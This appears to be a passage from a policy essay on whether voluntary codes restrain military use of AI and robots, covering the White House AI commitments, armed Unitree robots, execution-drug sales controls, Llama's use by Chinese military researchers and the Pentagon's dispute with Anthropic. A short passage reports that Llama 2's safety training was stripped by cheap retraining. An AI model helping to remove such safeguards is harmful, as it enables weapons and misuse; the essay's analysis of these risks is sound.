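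Bangladesh offers the best evidence that a code's design affects whether it is enforced. The Accord enforced its rules across hundreds of brands and more than a thousand factories, in a country whose government had let an unsafe building fill with workers. But a rival scheme set up by North American retailers, including Walmart and Gap, also inspected factories and dropped those that refused repairs, even though no unions were parties to it and it gave them no right to arbitration. Binding arbitration may therefore have mattered less than having inspectors and large customers who acted on their reports. The brands signed the Accord only after more than 1,100 deaths.

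An industry's setting seems to largely determine whether companies will accept an enforced code, while the code's design seems to determine how much it achieves once accepted. This explanation fits all four cases, but four cases can't prove it.

The customers of guard companies and garment factories wanted the good conduct that the codes required, or at least wanted to avoid blame when it was missing, and insurers wanted safe reactors. A company that keeps a weapons pledge refuses to sell something its customer wants, so customer pressure, which helped enforce the other codes, works against the pledge.

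### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on safety, security and public trust. The White House created no system for monitoring the commitments and no penalty for breaking them. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to have people probe their models for dangerous abilities, to label AI-made images and sound, and to protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They did not promise to limit military use.

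Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, tried to find out what the companies had done. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They searched for documents that each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024, and gave the company a point for each indicator the documents showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

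The average company scored 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13 percent, or four points. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labeling AI-made images and sound | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
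| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information on risks | 53% |
| Testing models for dangerous abilities | 35% |
| Using AI for society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper is inconsistent about Palantir. The average is 17 percent if Palantir gets no points for securing model weights and 23 percent if it gets full marks. The top score is inflated because several companies make no images or sound and got full marks for a promise that didn't apply to them. The eight companies that do make images or sound averaged 84 percent.

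A low score means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company had kept its word, which doesn't prove that the company broke it. The companies had promised to publish such evidence only in the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reasons not to describe in detail how they guard model weights. The scoring also involved a lot of judgment. The two researchers agreed at first on 76 percent of the points, when two people tossing coins would agree on about half. Much of the difficulty came from the wording. For example, the team had to decide for itself what counted as keeping the promise to advance privacy.

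The companies that signed first scored 69 percent on average, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better. If so, the scores reflect existing practices more than the effect of signing. The study can't separate the two because nobody had scored the companies before they signed.

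Companies did best on the promises that already served their interests, as in the chemical industry with accidents and pollution. All 16 described what their models can do, which helps sell them. Only two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had an arrangement to share non-public information with the government, and none satisfied the indicator on helping citizens understand the technology.

Although it carried no penalty, scoring exposed claims that companies had been able to make unchallenged. Salesforce, for example, counted its program of rewards for reporting security flaws toward the commitments, but got no point because it had not stated that the program covered its AI systems. Anthropic now keeps a public page that lists what it has done on each of its commitments, and Wang and colleagues recommend that the other companies do the same. They also want future commitments to specify what evidence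 would show that a company has met them, and suggest a public report six months after signing.

There is no evidence yet that the scores changed anyone's conduct, and a company could raise its score by publishing more. Scores may have more effect when companies are rated repeatedly. Danone's rating on formula marketing rose from 46 percent in 2018 to 68 percent in 2021, according to NutraIngredients' *Danone tops responsible marketing list* (2021). But in 2024 it was no higher than 33 percent. ATNI had seen some improvement in the industry since 2021, so the fall probably reflects a stricter test rather than worse behavior. Repeated ratings give managers a score to aim for rather than compliance itself, and after several rounds none of the companies complied fully with the code.

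### Rating the weapons pledges

The weapons pledges have less enforcement behind them than the security companies' code, and some have less than the White House commitments, which outsiders at least scored. The table rates the robot makers' 2022 letter and the main AI pledges on the six steps. Three of the four are each a single company's promise, so the entry test doesn't apply because there are no members to admit.

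OpenAI and Anthropic can penalize customers that break their rules by cutting them off, but nobody has comparable power over either company if it decides to allow what it had prohibited. Contracts and statutes could provide that power.

A poor rating also doesn't mean a company will break its promise. Anthropic's limits rate badly on almost every step, yet the company has held to them even though doing so has hurt it badly. Its pledge depends on the people who run the company, and the most powerful outside party in the case has punished it for keeping its word.

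| Step | Robot makers' letter (2022) | Google's principles (2018–2025) | OpenAI's red lines and contract (2026) | Anthropic's limits (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry test | None; a signature was enough | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Inspection | None; each company judges itself | Weak; internal review only | Partial; its own filters and cleared staff, no independent inspector | Partial; its own safeguards, no independent inspector |
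| Publication | None | Weak; no regular record of contracts refused | Weak; published parts of the contract, not how the military uses the models | Weak; made its refusal public, but nobody reports on classified use |
| Penalty | None, not even expulsion | None, apart from protests and resignations by staff | Can cut off the customer; none for OpenAI | Can cut off the customer; none for Anthropic |
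| Outside power | None; the signatories asked for a law | None | Works against the pledge; the government is the customer | Works against the pledge; the Pentagon blacklisted the company |
| Way to revise the rules | None | Google alone, which deleted the clause | OpenAI alone for its red lines; both parties for the contract | Anthropic alone |

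## Keeping customers from arming the product

OpenAI and Anthropic can cut off a customer that breaks their rules, because the customer depends on them for every answer. A robot maker has less power, since a walking robot keeps working after the sale even if its owner mounts a weapon on it. The six signatories of the 2022 letter still promised not to support others in weaponizing their robots, and to review customers' intended uses when possible. To keep those promises, they need some control over end use, meaning what the final holder of a product does with it, which may differ from what the first buyer said.

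A maker can try to control how customers use its product by screening buyers, restricting use in the terms of sale, building in technical locks, looking for misuse after the sale, and penalizing customers who break the terms. A model that customers can reach only through the maker's cloud is the easiest to control. A robot that a university buys and passes on is harder, and an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, is harder still.

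### From the sale to the penalty

In February 2021 MSCHF, a group of American artists, announced that it had bought a Spot and would put a paintball gun on it and let strangers drive it over the internet. Boston Dynamics condemned the plan and said that it checked every order against the US government's lists of banned buyers, and that a buyer who broke its terms of sale would lose the warranty and any further updates, repairs or replacements. MSCHF went ahead anyway. The safeguards had little effect on a buyer who had passed the check and didn't mind losing the warranty.

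Spot costs about $75,000, so its maker can afford to look into each buyer. Unitree sold 23,037 robot dogs in 2025 at an average of about 30,000 yuan (roughly $4,200) and ended the year with 516 employees, according to its stock market prospectus, *招股说明书* (2026). Distributors accounted for 38 percent of its sales, so for many robots the company deals only with a middleman. Its five largest customers accounted for just 12 percent, so it would learn little by watching a few big accounts.

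Universities are hard to screen because they have an obvious innocent use for a robot. A laboratory may honestly buy one to study how legs move, then lend it to a military partner a year later. The maker can require buyers to ask before passing the robot on, but it then has to detect those who don't.

AI companies that sell access through the cloud have trouble with middlemen too. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but Chinese-owned firms registered elsewhere could still open accounts. In September 2025 the company began refusing customers that are more than half owned by firms from countries it doesn't serve.

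Terms of sale bind the buyer who accepted them but not later owners. Patents don't solve this problem, at least in the United States. In a 2017 case about refilled printer cartridges, the Supreme Court ruled that a company gives up its patent rights over a product by selling it, whatever restrictions it attaches. Companies usually license software, though, and a license can apply to anyone who runs the program. A robot maker could therefore use its software license to forbid later owners from arming the robot, but it would still have to find and sue violators.

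Technical locks may not stop a customer from arming a robot, because a rifle mounted on its back can have its own battery, camera, radio and trigger motor and need the robot only to carry it. The robot's software detects only extra weight, which could be a toolbox. A maker could seal the mounting points or block attachments it hasn't approved, but many customers buy these robots to attach things to them. Unitree tells investors that developers can add attachments, change the hardware and swap modules, and that it has published 43 open-source projects.

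Locks on an open-weight model are weaker. Its developer can train it to refuse questions about weapons, but anyone who has the weights can retrain it to answer them. In 2023, Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, for less than $200. Filters on a cloud model are much harder to remove because they run on the maker's computers.

Ideally, a robot maker would stay in contact with its robots after the sale to detect misuse. Some of Unitree's robots did stay connected. In March 2025 security researchers reported that the company's Go1 came with an undisclosed remote-access service, switched on by default, that let anyone with the right key watch the robot's video and get into its systems. They counted 1,900 connected robots, according to the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025). The researchers called the service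 a backdoor because owners had never agreed to it. Unitree replied that hackers had illegally obtained the keys to a third-party service, according to iTiger's *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities*.

A company that wanted to find armed robots and switch them off would need much the same connection, but with the owner's knowledge and better security. Many buyers would not accept it, especially from a Chinese company, and an army could keep its robots offline. In practice, makers mostly learn about armed robots when somebody publishes a video of one.

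The penalties are light as well. Voiding the warranty means little to a soldier who expects to lose the robot. Refusing repairs hurts the owner of a Spot more than the owner of a $1,600 Go2, who can buy another from a shop. Other companies can also supply the parts. Ben Katz worked on a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that Unitree's Go series closely resembles, and he published the design of the robot's motor units in a thesis. Martina reports that he found Chinese copies for sale online within six months.

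| Step | Robot resold through a university | Open-weight model | Cloud model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening the buyer | Covers the university, not whoever gets the robot next | None, since anyone can copy the files | Checks on each account, which middlemen and false identities can defeat |
| Terms | Bind the university only, apart from the software license | A license comes with every copy, but few courts can reach a foreign army | Bind the account holder, and the maker can tighten them later |
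| Technical locks | Useless against a gun with its own trigger | Cheap to remove by further training | Filters that the customer can't alter |
| Detecting misuse | Mostly through videos | Mostly through users' own publications | Through usage logs, if the maker can see them |
| Penalties | Lost warranty, repairs and parts | An end to the license, which leaves the files working | Loss of access at once |

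Cloud makers can lose most of these advantages by selling through another company or onto a network they can't inspect.

### Unitree's record

Unitree knew about the problem two months before it signed the letter. When what looked like an armed Go1 appeared at the Russian arms fair in August 2022, co-founder Chen Li said that all the company's products were for civilians and that it did not support military uses. The company could not trace the robot and blamed resellers, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese robotic dog maker Unitree distances itself from Russian report* (2022).

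In December 2022, soon after Unitree's pledge, North University of China, a school with a long history of weapons research, recorded that it had bought Unitree equipment for "weapon science and technology" applications. The investigative firm Kharon found the entry in procurement documents. Kharon searched purchases from 2018 to May 2025 and found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held government or military licenses for classified defense work. At least five were on American or Canadian export control lists. One of them, the Harbin Institute of Technology, had been listed since 2020 because the US government accused it of seeking American technology for Chinese missile programs. Some of the purchases may predate the pledge, and universities also buy robots for ordinary teaching and research.

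US Marines also armed a Unitree robot, attaching a rocket launcher to a Go1 in a September 2023 exercise so that they could fire it remotely, according to Martina. Kharon dates the test to November. In September 2023, the US Army got a waiver from rules that favor American products so that it could buy two Unitree robots, on the grounds that American firms could not supply enough robots of satisfactory quality. Reuters could not establish whether the Army bought them.

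The Chinese army's use of Unitree robots became public in May 2024, when state television showed the company's B1 robots in a joint exercise with Cambodia. A modified B1 fired an assault rifle mounted on its back. A Chinese soldier told the broadcaster that the robot could replace people "in reconnaissance and target strikes". In April 2025 the military released a film titled "The Robot Dog's Time to Kill Has Come", in which a robot with an automatic rifle runs beside soldiers and hits a target. A close-up shows the logo of Unitree's Go2. That July a vocational college in Chongqing posted pictures of a training exercise in which one Unitree robot carried a rifle and another launched a rocket across an athletic field. State media credited the demonstration to students, teachers and a military training team.

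Unitree says it does not sell to China's military. In August 2025 it said that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all military modifications, according to Sun (2026), in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*. An armed version of its AS2-W, a robot with wheels on its legs, still appeared in joint drills in Mongolia in the summer of 2026, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *China outs Nvidia-powered AS2-W quad-wheel 'robot wolf'*.

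### What the Pentagon's list proves

On June 8, 2026, the Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies, known as the 1260H list after a section of a 2021 defense law. It had published a similar version in February and deleted it at once without explanation, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). A company on the list may still sell its products in the United States. But the Pentagon has been barred from signing contracts with listed companies since June 30, 2026, and from June 30, 2027, it may not buy goods or services containing their products from other suppliers, with an exception for components.

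The stated reasons for listing Unitree have nothing to do with weapons on robots, so the listing is not an official finding that the company broke its pledge. The Federal Register, where the US government publishes its official notices, gives two reasons. The Chinese commission that manages state-owned companies indirectly owns part of Unitree and is indirectly affiliated with it, and Unitree has received state help as a "Little Giant", a label the Chinese government gives to promising specialized firms. The same notice cites a military production license for one company and ties to the army for several others, but neither for Unitree.

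Scott Kennedy of CSIS complained in The Wire China (2026) that the notice does not explain what "affiliated" means. He also expected that, for now, the list would have "very limited material consequences" for the companies on it. American universities, police departments and the military had regularly bought Unitree robots.

The record hasn't visibly hurt Unitree with investors either. The company was worth about $9 billion shortly before its shares began trading in Shanghai in August 2026. Its prospectus, from two weeks before the listing, warned that an American blacklisting could hurt foreign sales, which made up 44 percent of its business in 2025.

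### A broken pledge or an empty one

Sun doesn't think Unitree is "really lying" when it blames third parties. He argues that the Chinese state brought the military to the company through a series of ordinary advantages, without an order, a classified contract or the company's consent. The Little Giant label brought tax breaks, cheaper finance and access to state buyers. Unitree's home city, Hangzhou, named it one of six favored technology firms, and officials in its district have a mandate to bring civilian firms into military projects. Universities bought its robots while the state was pressing them to do more defense research. In November 2025 a ministry made the founder, Wang Xingxing, vice-chair of a committee on humanoid robot standards, whose members include a defense conglomerate's research institute and several defense universities.

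A growing company would normally accept each of these steps. On this reading, Unitree kept its pledge, but the pledge had no effect because the robots reached the army through buyers who were entitled to own them. The Marines' test supports this reading. Nobody accuses Unitree of helping the US Marine Corps, so a picture of an armed Unitree robot doesn't by itself show that the company helped anyone.

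The case that Unitree broke the pledge rests on steps it could have taken but apparently did not. The letter called for a review of buyers "when possible". Checking buyers against public export control lists would have flagged at least five universities, and North University had stated its purpose in writing. Unitree might not have seen that document before the sale, or might have sold through a dealer, but it signed the letter knowing that dealers were its weak point. After the 2024 broadcast, it could have asked how the army got the robots and stopped supplying whoever was responsible. There is no public sign that it did. Unitree did not answer Kharon's questions about the exercises, any agreements with the army, or the sales to military-linked universities.

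Less can be inferred from a company's silence in China than elsewhere. Austin Wang of the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, told Kharon that under rules from March 2025, Unitree could not legally disclose what it knew about the army's use of its robots. But the rules do not limit whom the company can sell to.

The House committee made a more serious allegation, that Unitree signed a formal partnership in 2025 with Jianshe Industry, one of the developers of the Chinese army's armed "Machine Wolf". If the partnership covers robots for the army, it would be much better evidence of a breach than any film, and the excuse about third parties would fail. But the committee relied on articles from Chinese social media and financial websites, and it described talk of shared technology as speculation.

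Individual sales appear to bring Unitree little money. In March 2025, Tongji University, which has a record of bidding for army contracts, spent $1.15 million on Unitree products, about half a percent of the company's revenue for the year. A local outlet called it the largest order by any university. Unitree's tax breaks in the first nine months of 2025 were worth 75.9 million yuan, roughly nine times as much as the Tongji order. Unitree would have lost little revenue by refusing to sell to defense universities, but it might have lost its good standing with the government, which had also rescued it with emergency funding in 2017. Pressure from shareholders can't explain the company's choices, because Wang controlled about 69 percent of the votes before the stock market listing.

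There is no solid public evidence that Unitree mounted weapons on its robots, so it may have kept the letter's main promise. It probably broke the promise to review customers, at least by any demanding standard. Whether it supported others in weaponizing its robots depends on what it did after it learned who was arming them, and on what counts as "support", which the letter doesn't define. Sun's account explains why a company in Unitree's position would avoid examining its customers too closely, but it doesn't show that doing so was impossible.

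### Drugs for executions

Some drug companies went much further than the robot makers to control end use. Oklahoma could not get its usual execution drug, so in December 2010 it became the first American state to execute a prisoner with pentobarbital, a sedative that doctors use to treat severe seizures. Other states followed. Lundbeck, the Danish company that made the injectable form, objected in letters to the states but at first said it could not control what they did with the drug. Withdrawing it would also have harmed patients.

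In July 2011 Lundbeck restricted sales of the drug so that hospitals could still buy it but executioners could not. It sent all orders through a specialty pharmacy, which turned away prisons in states that carried out executions. Every buyer had to sign a statement that the drug was for its own use and that it would not resell any without Lundbeck's written permission. When Lundbeck sold the product to an American company, Akorn, that December, it required Akorn to keep the restrictions. The robot makers' letter includes no similar requirement for a signatory's buyer.

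Pfizer adopted similar controls in May 2016 for seven drugs that states used or might use in executions. It sold them only to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers, who had to agree not to resell them to prisons for lethal injections. Government buyers had to certify that they wanted the drugs for patients. More than twenty other companies already had restrictions, and campaigners said that Pfizer's decision closed the last unrestricted source of federally approved drugs for executions.

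Some states turned instead to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and don't need federal approval for each product. South Dakota used compounded pentobarbital in 2012, and Texas began to do so in 2013. The pharmacy that supplied Texas asked for its drugs back when its role became public, but the state refused. Georgia and other states passed laws that kept suppliers' names secret. Other states switched to drugs that no company had yet restricted, such as the sedative midazolam.

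In at least one case, a state allegedly misled the seller. McKesson, a large American drug distributor, sued Arkansas in April 2017, saying the state's prison department had used a doctor's license to make its order for 100 vials of a muscle-paralyzing Pfizer drug look medical. McKesson had refunded the money, but the state kept the drug. Local judges twice blocked its use, but the state's highest court lifted both orders, and Arkansas then executed four men in eight days.

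Other lawsuits had mixed results. In July 2018 a Nevada judge stopped an execution hours before it was due, after the drug maker Alvogen claimed that the state had obtained its midazolam by subterfuge. The execution never took place. The next month the German company Fresenius Kabi asked a federal court to stop Nebraska from using drugs it believed were its own products. The court refused, and Nebraska carried out the execution.

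The restrictions still had an effect. South Carolina went from May 2011 to September 2024 without an execution, largely because it could not get drugs, and resumed only after passing a secrecy law. Executions nationwide fell from 43 in 2011 to 20 in 2016, though other causes, including fewer death sentences, contributed to that decline. The total was above 40 again in 2025. Alabama has used nitrogen gas since 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025.

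Drug companies had advantages that robot makers lack. Approved injectable drugs come from few factories and pass through licensed wholesalers, whose records let a manufacturer trace a batch. Prisons bought very little, so refusing them cost almost nothing, and investors and European governments objected to the executions. Even so, determined governments got around the restrictions, since they could hide their suppliers by law and change the method of execution when one supply ran out. A robot maker that refuses an army faces the same kind of buyer, with fewer controls and more sales to lose.

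The drug companies' efforts also show how "support" could be given a definite meaning. Lundbeck identified the buyers it would refuse, named a channel through which every vial had to pass and made resale without permission a breach of contract, though it did not promise that no prisoner would ever die from its drug. A robot maker could similarly tie each serial number to a named user, require permission for resale and refuse to supply distributors that ignored the rule. These measures would not stop every armed robot, but if a video of one appeared, the company could not plausibly claim not to know where the machine came from.

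### Llama and the Chinese military

Meta could not build such a channel for Llama, because it gives the model away. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used an early 13-billion-weight Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. Six researchers from three institutions described it in a June 2024 paper. Two of those institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. The researchers adapted the model with about 100,000 records of military dialogue and said it did better than some other models that were roughly 90 percent as capable as GPT-4.

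Meta's rules for Llama forbid use for military purposes, warfare and espionage. The company said any use by the Chinese army was unauthorized, but it could do little to stop it. If a user breaks the rules, Meta can end the license, and the user must then delete the model. Meta can also sue in California or ask websites to remove copies, although it is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights. A Chinese military academy can ignore all of this because its copy runs on its own computers, where Meta cannot shut it off.

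Meta also played down the harm, calling the role of a single outdated model irrelevant given how much China was spending on AI. This is partly fair, since ChatBIT was a small project, there is no public evidence that troops used it, and Chinese companies now publish strong open models of their own. Without Llama, the researchers could have started from another model, though perhaps later and with a weaker one. But if the breach was harmless because other models were available, then the ban Meta had presented as one of its safeguards was pointless.

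Anthropic or OpenAI would have had more ways to stop the same researchers. Either company could have refused the account, noticed repeated questions about military operations, or cut off access once the paper appeared. The researchers might still have used false names or an intermediary, and they could have kept any answers they had already collected, but they would not have had their own copy of the model.

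Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that American defense agencies and their contractors could use Llama, as an exception to its ban on military use. It later extended the offer to allied governments, so the ban now applies mainly to militaries that Meta has no practical way of stopping.

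## When the government is the customer

Meta exempted the American government and its contractors from its ban on military use. Governments usually push companies toward restraint, because an industry that doesn't restrain itself may face a law. But a government that wants to buy what a company has promised not to sell has little reason to threaten one, and it can make keeping the promise expensive. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all faced such a customer.

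### Restraint under the threat of a law

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled an industry that cuts pollution voluntarily to forestall a law. The companies first decide how much to cut. The public sees the result and decides whether to organize and lobby for a law, which takes time and money. If the public lobbies, the companies do too, and the government sets a standard that reflects the pressure from both sides.

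Companies can head off a law with a voluntary offer because organizing to win the law is costly for the public. Suppose a law would bring the public cleaner air worth 10 but cost the public 4 to win, for a net gain of 6. If the companies voluntarily offer cleaner air worth 6, the public has no reason to organize. The companies also gain if this costs them less than the law and the lobbying would. If organizing became easier and the law cost the public only 1 to win, the companies would have to offer 9, and they might prefer to fight. If it cost 10 or more, they would not need to offer anything.

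Each company would still rather free-ride, but the threat of a law can keep some of them from doing so, as in the example of the ten robot makers. Maxwell and colleagues found that companies can prevent a law in more situations when they coordinate than when they act separately, so they thought antitrust policy should let industries agree on such limits.

They tested the theory on the toxic releases that American factories have had to report since 1987. The government published the first figures in 1989, so campaigners no longer had to find out for themselves who was polluting, and the threat of regulation should have grown. Releases of 17 chemicals that no regulation limited at the time fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992.

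The economists also compared states, measuring the threat of regulation by the share of each state's population that belonged to the Sierra Club or the Natural Resources Defense Council. Factories in states with higher membership released less per dollar of goods shipped. Because people who care about the environment may choose to live in cleaner states, the economists used instrumental variables, predicting each state's membership from its education levels, voting and other factors.

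In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995, with no penalty for ignoring the request. Releases of these chemicals fell by 42 percent from 1991 to 1994, while those of the other reported chemicals fell by 22 percent. Maxwell and colleagues suggest that companies may have read the request as a sign that a federal rule would follow.

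These results fit the theory, but other explanations are possible. Nobody collected the figures before 1987, so the decline may have begun before the threat grew. A state with many graduates and few Republican voters may also have newer factories, which would pollute less even without the threat of a law.

Regulators can reward companies that show restraint as well as threaten those that don't. Toffel and Short studied a federal program that encouraged companies to look for and report their own violations. Facilities that committed to do so had fewer toxic accidents on average, and regulators scrutinized them less.

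### When the state wants the product

In the model, the government has no interests of its own and only responds to pressure. A defense ministry that wants to buy weapons does have an interest, and it will probably lobby against any law that would stop it. Suppose restraint costs a company 4 in lost contracts and would certainly prevent a law that would cost it 5. Restraint is then worthwhile only if the law would otherwise be more than 80 percent likely. If the ministry also penalizes companies that refuse to sell, any penalty above 1 makes restraint the worse choice, even if the law would otherwise be certain.

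Secrecy weakens the threat further. Factories must publish their toxic releases, but an army doesn't publish what it asks a language model on a classified network, which makes it hard for the public to organize against it. Maxwell and colleagues thought Montana was the only state where organizing was still too hard for campaigners to have any effect, and releases there did not fall relative to output. Campaigners may have similarly little effect on classified uses of AI.

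Congress can regulate what the Pentagon buys, and the Senate committee's draft bill on human control of weapons makes that a real threat. But the bill would mainly constrain the Pentagon, so an AI company has little reason to give up a contract to keep it from passing.

### Google

In 2018 Google's employees took the public's role in the model by organizing until continuing Project Maven would hurt the company. After thousands of them signed a petition against the project and several resigned, Google let the contract lapse and published its ban on weapons work.

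Google deleted its ban on AI weapons in February 2025 and signed a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million that July. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The records cover Google's contract and contracts worth up to the same amount for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. All four companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting". Anthropic was therefore as much a military supplier as the others, and its later dispute with the Pentagon was about two particular uses.

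Google still turned down some work, such as the drone-swarm contest it left after an ethics review in February 2026. Its staff could judge that project by its stated purpose, but the classified contract Google signed two months later allows "any lawful purpose", so its reviewers could not know in advance which uses they were approving.

Nearly 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and about a thousand had signed by early May (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called the result "shameful". Management told staff in a memo that Google "proudly" worked with the military and would continue to.

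Laura Nolan, a former Google employee who resigned over Maven, gave several reasons why the protest had less effect this time. She said layoffs had weakened employees' position across the industry, and companies hoped AI might replace some of their engineers. Google had also learned from Maven to restrict internal discussion, she said, and had closed many mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher who asked for anonymity said many colleagues hadn't heard of the contract because Google never clearly told them about it. The researcher doubted that current models could run on a weapon, but feared the contract would make it harder to insist on limits once better models could.

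Both are critics of the deal, and Google did not answer the magazine's questions. The smaller number of signatures might also mean that fewer employees now object to military work. By 2026, employees who objected had had eight years to leave, and anyone hired after February 2025 joined a company that no longer promised to avoid weapons.

Google's management also had better arguments than in 2018. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms, so it could say that refusing would achieve little. It could also point to the legal and business risks of refusing, which the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic had just shown.

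### OpenAI

OpenAI dropped the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy in January 2024, eighteen months before it signed its own $200 million contract. It announced its agreement for classified work in February 2026, within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, though it had said publicly that it supported Anthropic's two limits.

Some employees objected to the deal, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Amodei called the agreed safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo that soon leaked. Nolan reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The amendment of March 2 followed within days. This is the clearest case since Maven of public pressure changing a military AI contract, but the amendment tightened only the terms on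 surveillance of Americans. The sentence on autonomous weapons, which few ChatGPT customers would expect to affect them personally, did not change.

The Intercept's lawsuit also produced evidence of what the Pentagon had wanted from OpenAI. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that an updated version of the company's contract, numbered P00003, calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A model's refusal rate is the share of requests it declines.

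An OpenAI spokesperson says that the document is an earlier draft by the department, that OpenAI rejected the phrase, and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. There are reasons to doubt this account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. On February 6, OpenAI and the government signed a separate document recording their agreement to an expanded P00003. A government lawyer then confirmed to The Intercept that the version with the phrase was the signed one. Hours later, after the reporter had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

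Outsiders can't settle the question without the complete signed contract, but OpenAI's own account confirms that the Pentagon asked for the clause. The request isn't necessarily sinister. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. Any agency would want fewer refusals like those. But OpenAI relies partly on technical safeguards to make up for the loose wording of its contract. A model built to refuse as little as possible would be a weaker safeguard, and it might no longer decline uses that OpenAI has told the public it won't allow.

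### Anthropic

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives a chronology of the dispute that both sides mostly accept. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. The company's rules for Pentagon work were looser than its public ones. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

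Those two limits were purely contractual. Fortune had reported that Anthropic built safeguards for both into its models, but Lin treated it as undisputed that the company had no technical means of enforcing the limits on Pentagon work and could not see how the department used Claude. Anthropic's models have general values trained into them, which became important in the appeal.

In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon was planning to put Claude on a new platform and told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two. Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, began exchanging drafts in December. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. That month Amodei published a long essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous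 weapons, and in February he gave a newspaper interview on the subject.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The act lets the government compel companies to meet defense needs. Lin later pointed out that the two threats were inconsistent, because one treats a company as a danger to national security and the other as essential.

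Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as Hegseth's to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and many other agencies began to stop using Claude. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers asked Anthropic what the order meant for them.

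The designation hurt Anthropic far more than losing the contract did. The contract was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, at least twenty times the contract's annual value. In the simple example above, the penalty was many times larger than anything the company could have gained from restraint.

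The Pentagon kept negotiating anyway. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the formal letter of designation, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that they were "very close here". In April, Anthropic offered agencies early access to Mythos, a new model with strong cybersecurity skills, and discussed working together on it with senior White House officials. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began using Mythos.

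### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26. On August 27, she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim, striking down Trump's government-wide ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and one designation.

She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Her main evidence was the timing and the government's language. The two limits had been in Anthropic's terms for two years, but nobody in the department called the company a risk until the dispute became public. The government's only written justification, a four-page memo by Michael, listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

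The government's technical case had also weakened. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but the government later dropped its claim that the company could access models it had already delivered. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody fully understands. In Lin's account, the remaining issue was a lack of trust.

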